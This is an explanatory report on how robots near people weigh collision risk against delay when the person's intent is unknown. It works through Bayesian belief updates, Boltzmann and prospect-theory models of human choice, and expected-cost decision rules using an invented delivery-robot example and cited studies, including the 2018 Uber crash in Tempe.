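# How robots weigh the risk of harm when they cannot tell what a person intends

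## The problem of acting near a person whose intent is hidden

Human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with machines working close to people, such as delivery robots on pavements, assistive arms in homes and self-driving cars. These robots must choose their next movement before they know a person's intent, which is what engineers call what the person is about to do or wants from the robot. A robot may hurt someone if it predicts intent wrongly, but it gets little done if it never acts on a prediction. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, supplies several rules for trading harm against lost time, and these rules can lead to different movements in the same situation.

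Delivery robots illustrate the problem, since they can err by being too cautious or not cautious enough. In The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first*, the technology analyst Dan Ives estimates that roughly 5,000 operate in the United States, mostly without incident. The same article describes robots that blocked ambulances and clogged walkways, and others that collided with trucks and trains.

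A 32-year-old cyclist in Jersey City is threatening to sue over a collision with a delivery robot, according to a Korean newspaper report by 이 (2026), *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고*. He alleges that the robot cut in front of him in October 2025, throwing him over his handlebars and leaving him with concussion and a broken collarbone. The manufacturer, Avride, confirmed the accident but declined to give details. The company states on its website that its robot stops at once for unexpected objects and never collides with people. It is unclear from the cyclist's account whether the robot failed to detect him or detected him and misjudged where he was heading. Only the second would be a bad choice made without knowing his intent.

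### Two kinds of hidden intent

"Intent" covers two unknowns. One is what a person is about to do. *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026) describes a planner for robots in crowds that models each nearby person as having a goal from a finite list of places. The robot observes each person's position but not their goal, so it keeps a probability for every goal each person might have.

The other unknown is what a person wants the robot to do. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024), a robot sorts objects into three bins after seeing a person's example. The person intends the bins for vegetables, children's toys and miscellaneous orange things, but does not say so. A toy crab is easy to place, but a carrot could go with the vegetables or the orange things, so the robot must guess or ask. The assistive robot in *HEIR* (2026)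 faces the same difficulty with more information. Its model receives a spoken or written instruction, a view from the person's side marked to show where attention went, and four views from the robot, and it must write out the concrete action the person wants.

A robot can be unsure both what a person will do next and what the person wants it to do. In the setting of *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024), a person tidying a bedroom wants all the books in a box and asks the robot to hand over a particular book. The tidying goal predicts what the person will do next, and the request determines what the robot should do. Because the request serves the goal, the robot can use the person's movements to clear up an ambiguous instruction.

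An unclear instruction and a bystander's hidden intent look alike mathematically. Each is a variable that the robot cannot observe, with a handful of possible values, and how good each action is depends on it. Lidard and colleagues therefore use one model for sorting and for moving around people, and they let the variable change over time because people change their minds. The two problems differ a good deal in practice. A robot can usually ask the person who gave it a job what they meant, but not a stranger two steps from the kerb. A misread instruction also usually leads to a minor mistake, such as a carrot in the wrong bin, although an assistive robot that misunderstands a request can hurt someone.

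The designer chooses how finely to describe a person's intent. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review of robots in bodily contact with people, uses the word for the exact path and force of a movement, for a goal such as turning left or handing over an object, and, at the highest level, for plans and preferences. A finer description lets the robot predict more but is harder to infer. It can also include distinctions that don't affect the robot's choice, since hidden intent matters to that choice only when different intents call for different actions. As Lidard and colleagues point out, a robot doesn't need to know whether a person means "vegetables" or "produce" if both go in the same bin.

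### The running example and its vocabulary

The example used throughout is invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A delivery robot approaches a person standing at the edge of its path. There is a 0.1 probability that the person intends to cross in front of it, and otherwise the person stays put. The robot has three options.

| Action | Delay | Chance of collision if the person crosses | Chance of collision if the person stays | Overall chance of collision |
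|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 s | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Creep | 3 s | 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Wait | 8 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the chance that the person crosses times the chance of a collision if they do. For going, this is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

The *state* is everything that affects what happens next: the positions, the speeds and the person's intent. The robot observes all of it except the intent. A model of repeated choice in which part of the state is hidden is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An *action* is what the robot does at one moment. Here it can go, creep or wait. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, such as "wait if the chance that the person will cross is above one in twenty, otherwise go".

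Modellers put a person's intent in the state and let the robot learn about it because intent persists from one moment to the next. A person who has begun to lean towards the road is more likely to be in the road a second later. In the standard model in *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021), a survey of risk in automatic control, the next state depends on the present state, the action and a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The disturbance at one moment is independent of the disturbance at any other, so a robot that treated the person's steps as disturbances would learn nothing about the next step from the last one.

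What the robot knows about intent at any moment is its *belief*, a probability for each possible intent. Here the belief is 0.1 for crossing and 0.9 for staying. *Bayes' rule* says how to revise it after an observation: multiply the old probability of each intent by the probability of that observation under that intent, then rescale so that the results add up to one. In symbols, with $b(i)$ for the belief in intent $i$ and $o$ for the observation,

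$$b'(i) = \frac{P(o \mid i)\, b(i)}{\sum_j P(o \mid j)\, b(j)}.$$

Suppose the person turns their head towards the road, and people who mean to cross do this three times as often as people who do not. The odds that the person means to cross rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the robot's estimate of the probability from 0.1 to 0.25.

A *cost* is the number a planner gives an outcome, and lower is better. The example measures cost in seconds of delay, and a collision adds a further $H$ seconds, normally 1,000. *Harm* is the part of the cost that comes from the collision. A thousand seconds is a little under 17 minutes, which would be far too low for an injury such as a broken collarbone. The example uses that value to keep the arithmetic simple, and much of the analysis depends on what happens when it changes.

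Belief and costs together give each action a probability distribution over costs. Going has a cost of zero with probability 0.98 and 1,000 seconds with probability 0.02. Creeping has a cost of 3 seconds with probability 0.999 and 1,003 seconds with probability 0.001. Waiting has a certain cost of 8 seconds. The robot needs a rule, called a *decision criterion*, to choose among these distributions. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) formalise this rule as a risk metric, a function that turns a distribution of costs into one number, so that the robot can pick the action with the lowest number. The average cost and the worst possible cost are two such functions. A criterion may also set limits. In Wang and Chapman's general form, the planner minimises one quantity while keeping others within stated bounds. For example, it might minimise delay while keeping the chance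 of a collision below one in five hundred.

### Why the robot cannot have both safety and speed

Waiting is the only action that rules out a collision, but it delays the robot by 8 seconds every time. The robot avoids all delay only if it goes, and then it hits someone in 2 per cent of meetings. Choosing among the actions at random does not help, because there is some chance of a collision if the robot ever goes or creeps, and if it never does, it always loses the full 8 seconds.

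In 1,000 meetings between a robot and a person, about 100 of the people mean to cross. A robot that always goes will hit about 20 of them. One that always creeps will hit about one and lose 50 minutes. One that always waits will hit nobody but lose 2 hours and 13 minutes, and 2 hours of that is spent on the 900 people who were never going to move, because the robot can't tell them from the other 100. If it could, it would pass the 900 at full speed and wait only for the 100, hitting nobody and losing about 13 minutes.

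Tests with more realistic robots show the same tension. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a controller that adjusted its safety margin to the situation slowed down and let a pedestrian pass, while a controller that ignored uncertainty cut across and hit one. The paper reports that its own method had the best balance of efficiency and safety across five test scenarios. The collision comes from one illustrative run, so it is weak evidence of how often such collisions happen.

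The trade-off also depends on what the robot can do. *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* compares two versions of its planner. One searches a limited space of movements, predicts a collision and slows the robot down. The other also searches over different paths and finds a right turn that takes the robot around the people. If the invented robot had a fourth action, a detour with a 2-second delay and no chance of collision, it would have no reason to creep or wait. It would still have to choose between a 2-second delay and a small risk.

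Waiting can also cause harm. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes a rescue robot that can take a planned route and perhaps get stuck, or look for another route while a victim's condition worsens. Similarly, a delivery robot that stops in front of an ambulance can delay it. This report's example excludes such cases by assuming that a waiting robot harms nobody.

For the hypothetical robot's planner to weigh harm against delay, someone must decide how many seconds of delay a collision is equivalent to, and whether a 2 per cent chance of a collision should count as 2 per cent of that figure or more. Measuring both in seconds also obscures the fact that the delay falls on the operator and the customer, while the injury falls on the pedestrian.

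The 0.1 chance of crossing usually comes from a prediction model, and Lidard and colleagues warn that learned predictors of human movement can make wrong predictions with high confidence. If the true chance is 0.3, going causes a collision in 6 per cent of meetings instead of 2, and the robot's own calculations would not reveal the error.

The planner may also do better by delaying the decision to find out more. During the three seconds the robot spends creeping, the person may step forward, step back or wave it on. The figures in the table don't include the value of this information.

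### Where the criteria came from

Most of the rules for weighing risk are older than robotics, and several come from finance. Wang and Chapman trace utility, the idea that the same outcome can matter more to one person than to another, to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the modern analysis of expected utility as a model of choice, in which a decision-maker assigns a value to each outcome and chooses the action with the best average value. For costs, a curve that gets steeper as losses grow expresses aversion to risk, because one loss of 1,000 seconds then counts for more than a hundred losses of 10 seconds.

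In the 1950s Harry Markowitz proposed judging an investment portfolio by its average return and its variance, the spread around that average. Variance is a crude measure of danger because it penalises unexpectedly good results as heavily as bad ones. In 1959 Abraham Charnes and William Cooper published a different approach, chance-constrained programming, which limits the probability of a bad event and lets the planner choose freely within that limit.

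Control engineers took up risk in the early 1970s. Until then they had mostly minimised average cost, or else guarded against the worst disturbance within fixed bounds. Risk-sensitive control replaced the average with an exponential utility, which *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model* (2021) describes as exaggerating large costs. For a random cost $Z$ and a positive number $\gamma$ that sets the degree of caution, it minimises

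$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log E\!\left[e^{\gamma Z}\right] \approx E[Z] + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(Z),$$

where the approximation holds if $\gamma$ times the variance is small. In that range the rule behaves much like Markowitz's, with variance added to the average as a penalty.

Exponential utility was appealing partly because the planner can work backwards from the end of the task, using only the current state at each step and no record of how it got there. Wang and Chapman report a simulated stormwater system for which the exponential rule took 10 minutes to compute, while a rule based on the worst share of outcomes took 136 hours on the same 30 processor cores. They had not tuned the code for speed, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, the difference in computing time helps explain why exponential utility was the most common risk measure in research on autonomous systems when they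 wrote, even though its parameter has no plain meaning that a safety official could check.

People in finance meanwhile moved on to measures of the tail, the rare and very bad end of a distribution. Banks used value at risk (VaR), a level that losses exceed with at most a stated probability, but it doesn't measure how bad the losses beyond that level are. In 1999 Philippe Artzner and colleagues set out four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and VaR lacks one of them. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share of outcomes, has all four and took its modern form in the early 2000s. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision revised its guidelines in 2014 to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk.

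Roboticists were late to take up this literature. When Majumdar and Pavone wrote in 2017, chance constraints were already common in motion planning, but they found that roboticists had paid very little attention to what makes a good measure of risk. Most used either the average or the worst case. Passengers would find little reassurance in hearing that a car does not crash on average, and a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". Majumdar and Pavone proposed borrowing the axioms from finance, with additions. They imagined a government agency that would require a robot's owner to deposit enough cash to cover the robot's potential costs, and they treated the size of the deposit as the robot's risk. By 2024 there were enough tail-risk methods for planning, control and verification for Akella and colleagues to survey them, including case studies of robots underground.

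The survey's first examples of uncertainty are uneven ground that knocks a robot off course, wind against an aircraft and smoke in front of a sensor. An engineer can measure these beforehand and model them as noise. The survey calls human behaviour "notably challenging to forecast". Near a person, the distribution of costs that all these measures take as input comes from the robot's belief about that person's intent, which the robot may have to form after watching for only a few seconds.

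## How a robot forms a belief about intent

The invented example assumed that people who mean to cross turn their heads three times as often as people who don't. A real robot needs a basis for such ratios, but nobody can record how people behave in every place and position where the robot might meet them. Many planners therefore start from a simple theory that people have somewhere they want to be and mostly take sensible steps towards it. The robot can then use this theory to infer a person's destination from their steps.

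### From a goal to a probability for each step

The designer lists the goals a person might have and scores every action for every goal. The score $Q(x,u;g)$ is high if action $u$, taken from position $x$, is a good way to reach goal $g$. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, planned flights for a small quadcopter around a walking person. They scored each step the person might take by adding its length to the straight-line distance from its end to the goal, then making the total negative so that shorter trips score higher.

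The Boltzmann model turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(u \mid x;\beta,g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;g)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u';g)}}.$$

The sum runs over all the actions open to the person. An action's probability rises exponentially with its score, and only differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly people favour better actions. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the best action.

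Suppose the far side of the delivery robot's path is four short steps from the person, who can step forward, stand still or step back. Let the score be minus the number of steps that would still separate them from where they want to be. For someone who wants to cross, the three actions score −3, −4 and −5. For someone who wants to stay put, they score −1, 0 and −1. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities of a step forward are

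$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{-4}+e^{-5}} \approx 0.67 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+1+e^{-1}} \approx 0.21.$$

The person steps forward. By Bayes' rule, the belief in crossing becomes

$$b'(\text{cross}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.67}{0.1 \times 0.67 + 0.9 \times 0.21} \approx 0.26.$$

If the collision chances in the example's table still hold, going now carries a 5 per cent risk instead of 2. If the person took a second step forward, the robot's belief that they intend to cross would rise to 0.72, because someone who meant to stay would by then be walking away from where they wanted to be.

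These results depend heavily on $\beta$. The same single step leads to very different beliefs:

| $\beta$ | Chance of a step forward if crossing | Chance of a step forward if staying | Belief in crossing after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Setting $\beta$ too high makes the robot draw firm conclusions from too little evidence, while setting it too low means it barely learns from what it sees.

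### From a belief to a map

A planner needs to know where the person might be when the robot arrives, and a belief about goals doesn't give that directly. The robot gets it by rolling the model forward. For each goal it works out the probability of each next step, moves the imagined person accordingly, and weights the results by its belief in that goal:

$$P(x_{t+1}) = \sum_g b(g) \sum_u P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u)\, P(u \mid x_t; \beta, g).$$

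In the example, with $\beta = 1$, this gives the person a 0.24 chance of taking another step into the path after the first step forward, a 0.24 chance of staying where they are and a 0.52 chance of returning to the edge. To look further ahead, the robot repeats the calculation from each of those positions, keeping the goal fixed within each imagined future. Two steps ahead, the person could be in any of five positions.

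The result is a map for each future moment that gives the probability of the person being in each cell. Fisac and colleagues' planner checks each point of a possible flight path against these maps and rejects any point where the chance of a collision is above 1 per cent. It uses the highest chance at any one moment as its estimate for the whole path, which is quick to compute but tends to underestimate the risk.

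### Predictors learned from data

A robot can also use a neural network trained on recordings of people walking or driving to predict trajectories, rather than scoring a list of goals. For example, the network might output three possible trajectories for a pedestrian's next few seconds, with weights of 0.7 for continuing along the pavement, 0.2 for crossing and 0.1 for stopping. The planner can use these weights much as it would use a belief. The trajectories can also reflect habits that no designer specified, such as slowing before a kerb or cutting a corner.

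Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, object that these networks often need a lot of computing power, may run too slowly to use in real time and are hard to inspect when someone's safety depends on them. They argue for a rival method, and much of their paper is about making it fast enough by running it on a graphics processor. The objection about inspection is harder to answer. If a Boltzmann model makes a bad prediction, an engineer can trace it to the goal, the score or the value of $\beta$, but a network's parameters can't be interpreted in this way. An engineer also can't assume that a trajectory with a weight of 0.1 will happen one time in ten unless someone has checked the trajectory weights against what people did.

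A network can fail to predict what a person will do, even though it has no written list of goals. The few trajectories it predicts may all be wrong, particularly if nobody in the training recordings behaved like the person in front of the robot.

### When the true intent is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the intents the designer listed, even if the true intent isn't one of them. Suppose a friend behind the person at the kerb calls to them, and they take a step back. Neither crossing nor staying explains this well, but staying explains it better. With $\beta = 3$, the robot's belief in staying rises from 0.90 to 0.99, even though the person is now doing something the model doesn't include. This mistake is harmless because they are walking away, but it would matter more if they were walking up to the robot to read its label.

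On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. One factor in the crash was that the goals the software could assign to people and objects did not fit her movement well. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then used that class to determine the object's goal. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane aimed to continue along the lane. An "other" had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay still. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could project their path from their observed speed and direction, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever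 an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next three seconds it switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", then settled on "bicycle". After each change it predicted that she would stay where she was. If the classification stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's. It didn't place her even partly in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

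The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) states that the software never classified the woman the car hit as a pedestrian. The software went wrong by giving her the goals of a vehicle and a bicycle, neither of which included crossing the road, and by repeatedly discarding the evidence of her movement. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reported that the car did not stop because nobody had programmed it to react to jaywalkers. The design did lack a goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks, but this had no effect in the crash because she was never classified as a pedestrian. A program that kept a probability for every combination of class and goal might have built up evidence that something was crossing, even without settling on what it was.

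Prediction was only one of several failures. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The design then suppressed braking for one second, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and ruled out emergency braking that could reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's risk management. Uber later changed the software to take an object's history into account. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber gave investigators its own estimate that the new version would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

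### Beta as confidence in the model

A longer list of goals helps, but nobody can list everything a person might do. Fisac and colleagues proposed that the robot should instead detect when its model is failing. Researchers usually treat $\beta$ as a trait of the person, with low values for people who behave erratically, but they treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model explains this person at this moment. If someone sensibly walks around a puddle that the robot can't see, their steps look random under the robot's model, so $\beta$ is low.

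The robot keeps a belief over possible values of $\beta$ and updates it as it would a belief over goals:

$$b'(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x;\beta,g)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x;\beta',g)\, b(\beta')}.$$

About ten values of $\beta$ were enough in practice. Between observations, the robot nudges its belief about $\beta$ back towards an even spread, so that recent steps count for more than old ones. If it is also unsure of the goal, it can keep a joint belief over $\beta$ and the goal.

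Suppose the delivery robot gives equal probability to $\beta = 3$, at which its model predicts the person's movements well, and $\beta = 0$, at which the model has no predictive value. The person then steps back. Averaged over the two goals, the probability of this step is 0.04 under $\beta = 3$ and 0.33 under $\beta = 0$, so the robot's confidence in its model falls from 0.5 to 0.11. After a second step back, it is below 0.001. The predicted positions of the person then spread out in both directions, and a planner with a fixed limit on the chance of collision has to leave more room.

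To test the idea, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared a robot that inferred $\beta$ with two that kept it fixed. One used a value of 0.05 and so relied very little on its model, while the other used 10 and relied on its model almost completely. The researchers measured how close the quadcopter came to the person and how long its trip took.

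| What the robot's model lacked | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the person walked straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| A coffee spill that the person walked around | Inferred $\beta$ kept further away than either fixed value | Inferred $\beta$ was faster than either |
| One goal: after two known goals, the person walked back to the start | Similar for all three | Inferred $\beta$ was several seconds faster than either |

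The paper concludes that inferring $\beta$ was safer and more efficient in both cases with something missing, but its measurements support the safety claim only for the spill. With the unlisted goal, the robot saved time without coming any closer to the person, which is useful but doesn't show that it was safer.

The robot with $\beta = 0.05$ came closer to people at the spill than the one that inferred $\beta$. This is surprising, because a robot with less confidence in its predictions should keep farther away. One possible reason is that a low $\beta$ describes a person who picks a new direction almost at random at every step. After nine one-metre steps, such a person is typically about three metres from where they started, while someone walking steadily to an unlisted goal is nine metres away. A low $\beta$ therefore makes the robot less sure of the person's direction, but the robot can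 still underestimate how far they will go.

The experiment also tested only two fixed values of $\beta$, both extreme, and not the moderate value an engineer would probably choose. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from inferring $\beta$ and how much from avoiding a bad setting. Another limit is that the people were recorded without a quadcopter present, so they couldn't react to one.

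Lu and colleagues' 2026 version is designed to run faster. It keeps a joint belief over $\beta$ and the goal, and predicts the future by simulating thousands of imagined people, called particles. The method samples a goal and a value of $\beta$ from the belief for each particle, then uses a graphics processor to move all the particles accordingly at once. With 8,192 particles and ten steps of prediction, one forecast took 0.008 seconds. Lu and colleagues report a 300-fold speed-up, but they compare against an uncompiled version of the same method on an ordinary processor. Compiled code on that processor took 0.229 seconds, so the graphics processor itself made the forecast about 29 times faster.

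Lu and colleagues then drove a robot at up to 1.1 metres a second around a room of people walking between goals that the robot didn't know. At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions for several people filled most of the free space. The researchers fixed this by assigning almost no probability to fast movement by anyone the camera saw standing still. That is reasonable in a crowded room but would be dangerous with the person at the kerb, who might suddenly dash into the road. The team reported several near-misses, which they attributed to errors in tracking people and to mismatches between the model and what people did. People also often adjusted their walking to the robot, which the model doesn't account for. The paper is good evidence that the calculation can be fast, but much weaker evidence that the robot is safer, because it doesn't compare the number of collisions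 or near-misses with a rival method's.

### People who change their minds

A person may also switch from one listed goal to another. Suppose someone has stood at the kerb so long that the robot's belief that they intend to cross has fallen to 0.001, and then they decide to cross. With $\beta = 1$, their first step forward raises the belief only to 0.003. The usual remedy is to assume that people occasionally change their minds. Before each update, the robot can mix its belief with an even split between the goals, giving the even split a weight of 5 per cent. The same step then raises the belief to 0.08, but the robot is also a little more cautious around people who are never going to move.

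Gradual forgetting works less well in longer tasks, where old actions may still matter after a change of plan. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, studied a robot that helps a person cook without knowing which recipe the person has in mind. If the cook switches from a salad to a stew, the chopped vegetables are still useful, so the robot shouldn't ignore that step. The robot tracks several subsets of the person's past actions and checks whether any of them fits a known way of cooking a recipe. If none fits, it infers that the person has changed goals and looks for past actions that fit with the latest one, starting with those common to many recipes.

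The researchers simulated all 870 possible switches between 30 recipes. They compared the method with a Bayesian filter that allows for changes of goal but relies mainly on recent actions. The new method identified the correct recipe sooner after a switch and wasted fewer steps, even when the simulated cook made a mistake 10 per cent of the time. Some of the advantage came from the robot's choice of actions. It did the generally useful jobs itself and left the person the ones that would reveal the recipe.

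The evidence from real people is limited to a single demonstration, in which one of the researchers started a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait. The method also requires a complete list of goals, has the person and robot take turns, and needs two to five seconds to choose each action. That delay may be acceptable in a kitchen, but it is far too long for a robot approaching someone at a kerb.

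### People who take or avoid risks

The Boltzmann model assumes that people are most likely to choose the action with the best average result. Psychologists have long known that this isn't how people treat risk. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, replaced the average with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both the size of an outcome and its probability. It gives an outcome worth $R$ the perceived value

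$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{a} & \text{if } R \ge 0,\\ -\lambda(-R)^{c} & \text{if } R < 0,\end{cases}$$

where $a$ and $c$ lie between 0 and 1. An exponent below 1 means that each extra point adds less than the one before, and $\lambda$ above 1 means that losses loom larger than gains. A probability $p$ of a gain becomes

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

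A $\gamma$ below 1 typically inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. Losses have a similar formula with its own exponent. If there are several possible gains, the theory applies $w$ to the probability of doing at least as well as each one and uses the differences between successive results as weights. The weighted sum of perceived values then replaces the average reward in the Boltzmann formula.

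Kwon and colleagues had people stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Because 21 is more than 20, the Boltzmann model predicts that people will choose the unstable tower at least half the time, whatever the rationality coefficient, but most people chose the stable one.

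Prospect theory can account for this. With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.61$, values picked here for illustration, the certain 20 points have a subjective value of $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. The 0.2 chance of 105 points is treated as a 0.26 chance of $\sqrt{105} \approx 10.2$, which is worth about 2.7. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the model predicts that 86 per cent of people will build the stable tower. The inflated probability makes the gamble more attractive, but the flattening of large rewards outweighs it.

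The 2021 version of *When Humans Aren't Optimal* by Kwon, Biyik and colleagues gives the real share as 84 per cent of the 50 people in the online study. In the laboratory, where ten people worked with the arm, it was 75 per cent of trials. The robot with the ordinary Boltzmann model kept reaching for the cup that the person wanted. With the prospect-theory model, pairs finished faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues use that distance as a sign of safety, since the arm had to make detours after getting in someone's way, but the sign is rather indirect because nobody measured contacts or near-contacts.

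Their driving study deals more with physical risk. In its scenario, a self-driving car is about to turn left while an oncoming driver approaches a yellow light. If the car predicts that the driver will sensibly stop, but the driver accelerates to make the light, they may collide. The researchers asked 30 people online what they would do as the driver, with a fine for running a red light and another for arriving late. Most people chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5 per cent chance of turning red and accelerating was the better choice on average. Prospect theory fitted these choices much better than the Boltzmann model, but the two fitted equally well when the light was 95 per cent likely to turn red.

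People in that survey therefore erred by being too cautious. A car that expected them to accelerate would have waited unnecessarily, but the wait wouldn't have caused a crash. The evidence that prospect theory can also predict reckless drivers comes from simulated choices. The survey's fines were imaginary too, and people may behave differently at a real junction.

There is also a statistical reason for doubt, because Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them. This nearly always makes the more flexible model look better, and prospect theory adds five parameters to the Boltzmann model's one. The 2021 version has a fairer test, in which 17 people played two maze games. The researchers fitted the models to each person's moves in one maze and used them to predict the moves in the other, and prospect theory still did better on average. The players weren't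 always cautious. Twelve of the 17 passed up a certain 2 points for a 5 per cent chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average.

The model is hard to use near pedestrians because it requires the rewards and probabilities as the person sees them. Kwon and colleagues could state these in points and fines, but a robot has no such figures for what someone at a kerb stands to gain by crossing now, or for how likely they think it is that the robot will stop.

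### People who ignore the danger

All of these models leave out whether the person has noticed the robot. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) adds this as a hidden variable with two values, concerned and unconcerned. A concerned person plans a few steps ahead, weighing progress towards their goal against effort and closeness to the robot. An unconcerned person plans the same way but ignores closeness, perhaps because they are a child, cannot see the robot or expect it to take full responsibility for avoiding them.

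The robot works out the best action for each type of person, concerned or unconcerned, and compares these with what the person does. It assumes that people take the best action for their type half the time and otherwise choose at random among 25 possible movements. The best action therefore has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5/25 = 0.52, and any other has a probability of 0.02. If the two types would act differently, a single movement that matches one of them shifts the odds by a factor of 26, so a robot that began with even odds would become 96 per cent sure. In an experiment, a small wheeled robot used this method to tell the two types apart, and its measure of deviation from its shortest path was 62 per cent higher with an unconcerned person than with a concerned one. This result comes from one simple crossing scenario, so the size of the difference probably won't carry over to other settings.

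The factor of 26 also makes the robot quick to reach a wrong conclusion. Someone who has seen the robot but is in a hurry may take the same step that the model predicts for someone who hasn't seen it. While the person is still far from the robot, both types are likely to take the same step, and the robot then learns nothing from it. The robot can recognise an unconcerned person only once a concerned one would have started to move away, and by then it has less room to stop.

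## Expected cost and the price of harm

The simplest way for a robot to act on its belief about a person's intent is to average. For each action, it multiplies the cost under each intent by its belief in that intent and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the lowest total:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_i b(i)\, C(i,a).$$

Here $C(i,a)$ is the average cost of action $a$ if the person's intent is $i$. The delivery robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to the person crossing, and a collision has a cost of $H$ = 1,000 seconds. The average cost is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 seconds for going, 3 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 4 seconds for creeping, and 8 seconds for waiting, so the robot creeps.

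### Why average

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that averaging follows from four conditions on how a decision-maker ranks gambles. The ranking must cover every pair of gambles. It must be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It must be continuous, so if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. It must also satisfy independence, so a robot that prefers creeping to going must prefer a coin toss between creeping and waiting to a coin toss between going and waiting, because the two tosses differ only in the half where it creeps or goes.

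Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they were minimising the average of some cost function. The conditions don't determine which function, and cost need not be proportional to time.

The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but a robot has only its own beliefs about them. Subjective expected utility theory extends the rule to that case. Majumdar and Pavone point out that the theory conflicts with experiments on people, who avoid gambles whose probabilities they don't know. This conflict is a serious problem for a description of human choice but a weaker objection to a rule for robots, since a designer may want a robot to be more consistent than people are.

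### Where the choice changes

$H$ is the price of harm, the delay that the robot treats as equivalent to one collision. At a belief of 0.1, going costs $0.02H$, creeping costs $3 + 0.001H$ and waiting costs 8. Going and creeping are equally good when

$$0.02H = 3 + 0.001H, \quad\text{so}\quad H = \frac{3}{0.019} \approx 158.$$

Creeping and waiting are equally good when $0.001H = 5$, which gives $H = 5{,}000$. The robot goes if $H$ is below 158 seconds, waits if it is above 5,000 and creeps in between. Two designers who disagree about whether a collision is worth 200 seconds or 4,000 would therefore both build robots that creep here.

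With the price fixed at 1,000, the robot's choice depends on its belief. If $p$ is the probability that the person crosses, the expected costs of going, creeping and waiting are $200p$, $3 + 10p$ and 8. The robot goes when $p$ is below about 0.016, creeps when $p$ is between that and 0.5, and waits when $p$ is higher. In the earlier example, one step forward raised the belief to 0.26 and a second raised it to 0.72, so the robot would keep creeping after the first step and stop after the second.

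In this example, the robot's choice depends only on the product $pH$. The robot goes if the product is below about 15.8 and waits if it is above 500. Predicting three times the true chance of crossing therefore has the same effect as setting $H$ three times too high.

### From one choice to a sequence

The table treats the meeting as a single decision, but a real robot can creep for half a second, see what the person does and choose again. A POMDP describes this kind of problem. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, used techniques from operations research to find the best actions in it. The model consists of:

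- the possible states, which here include the person's intent
- the robot's actions and the observations it might receive
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action
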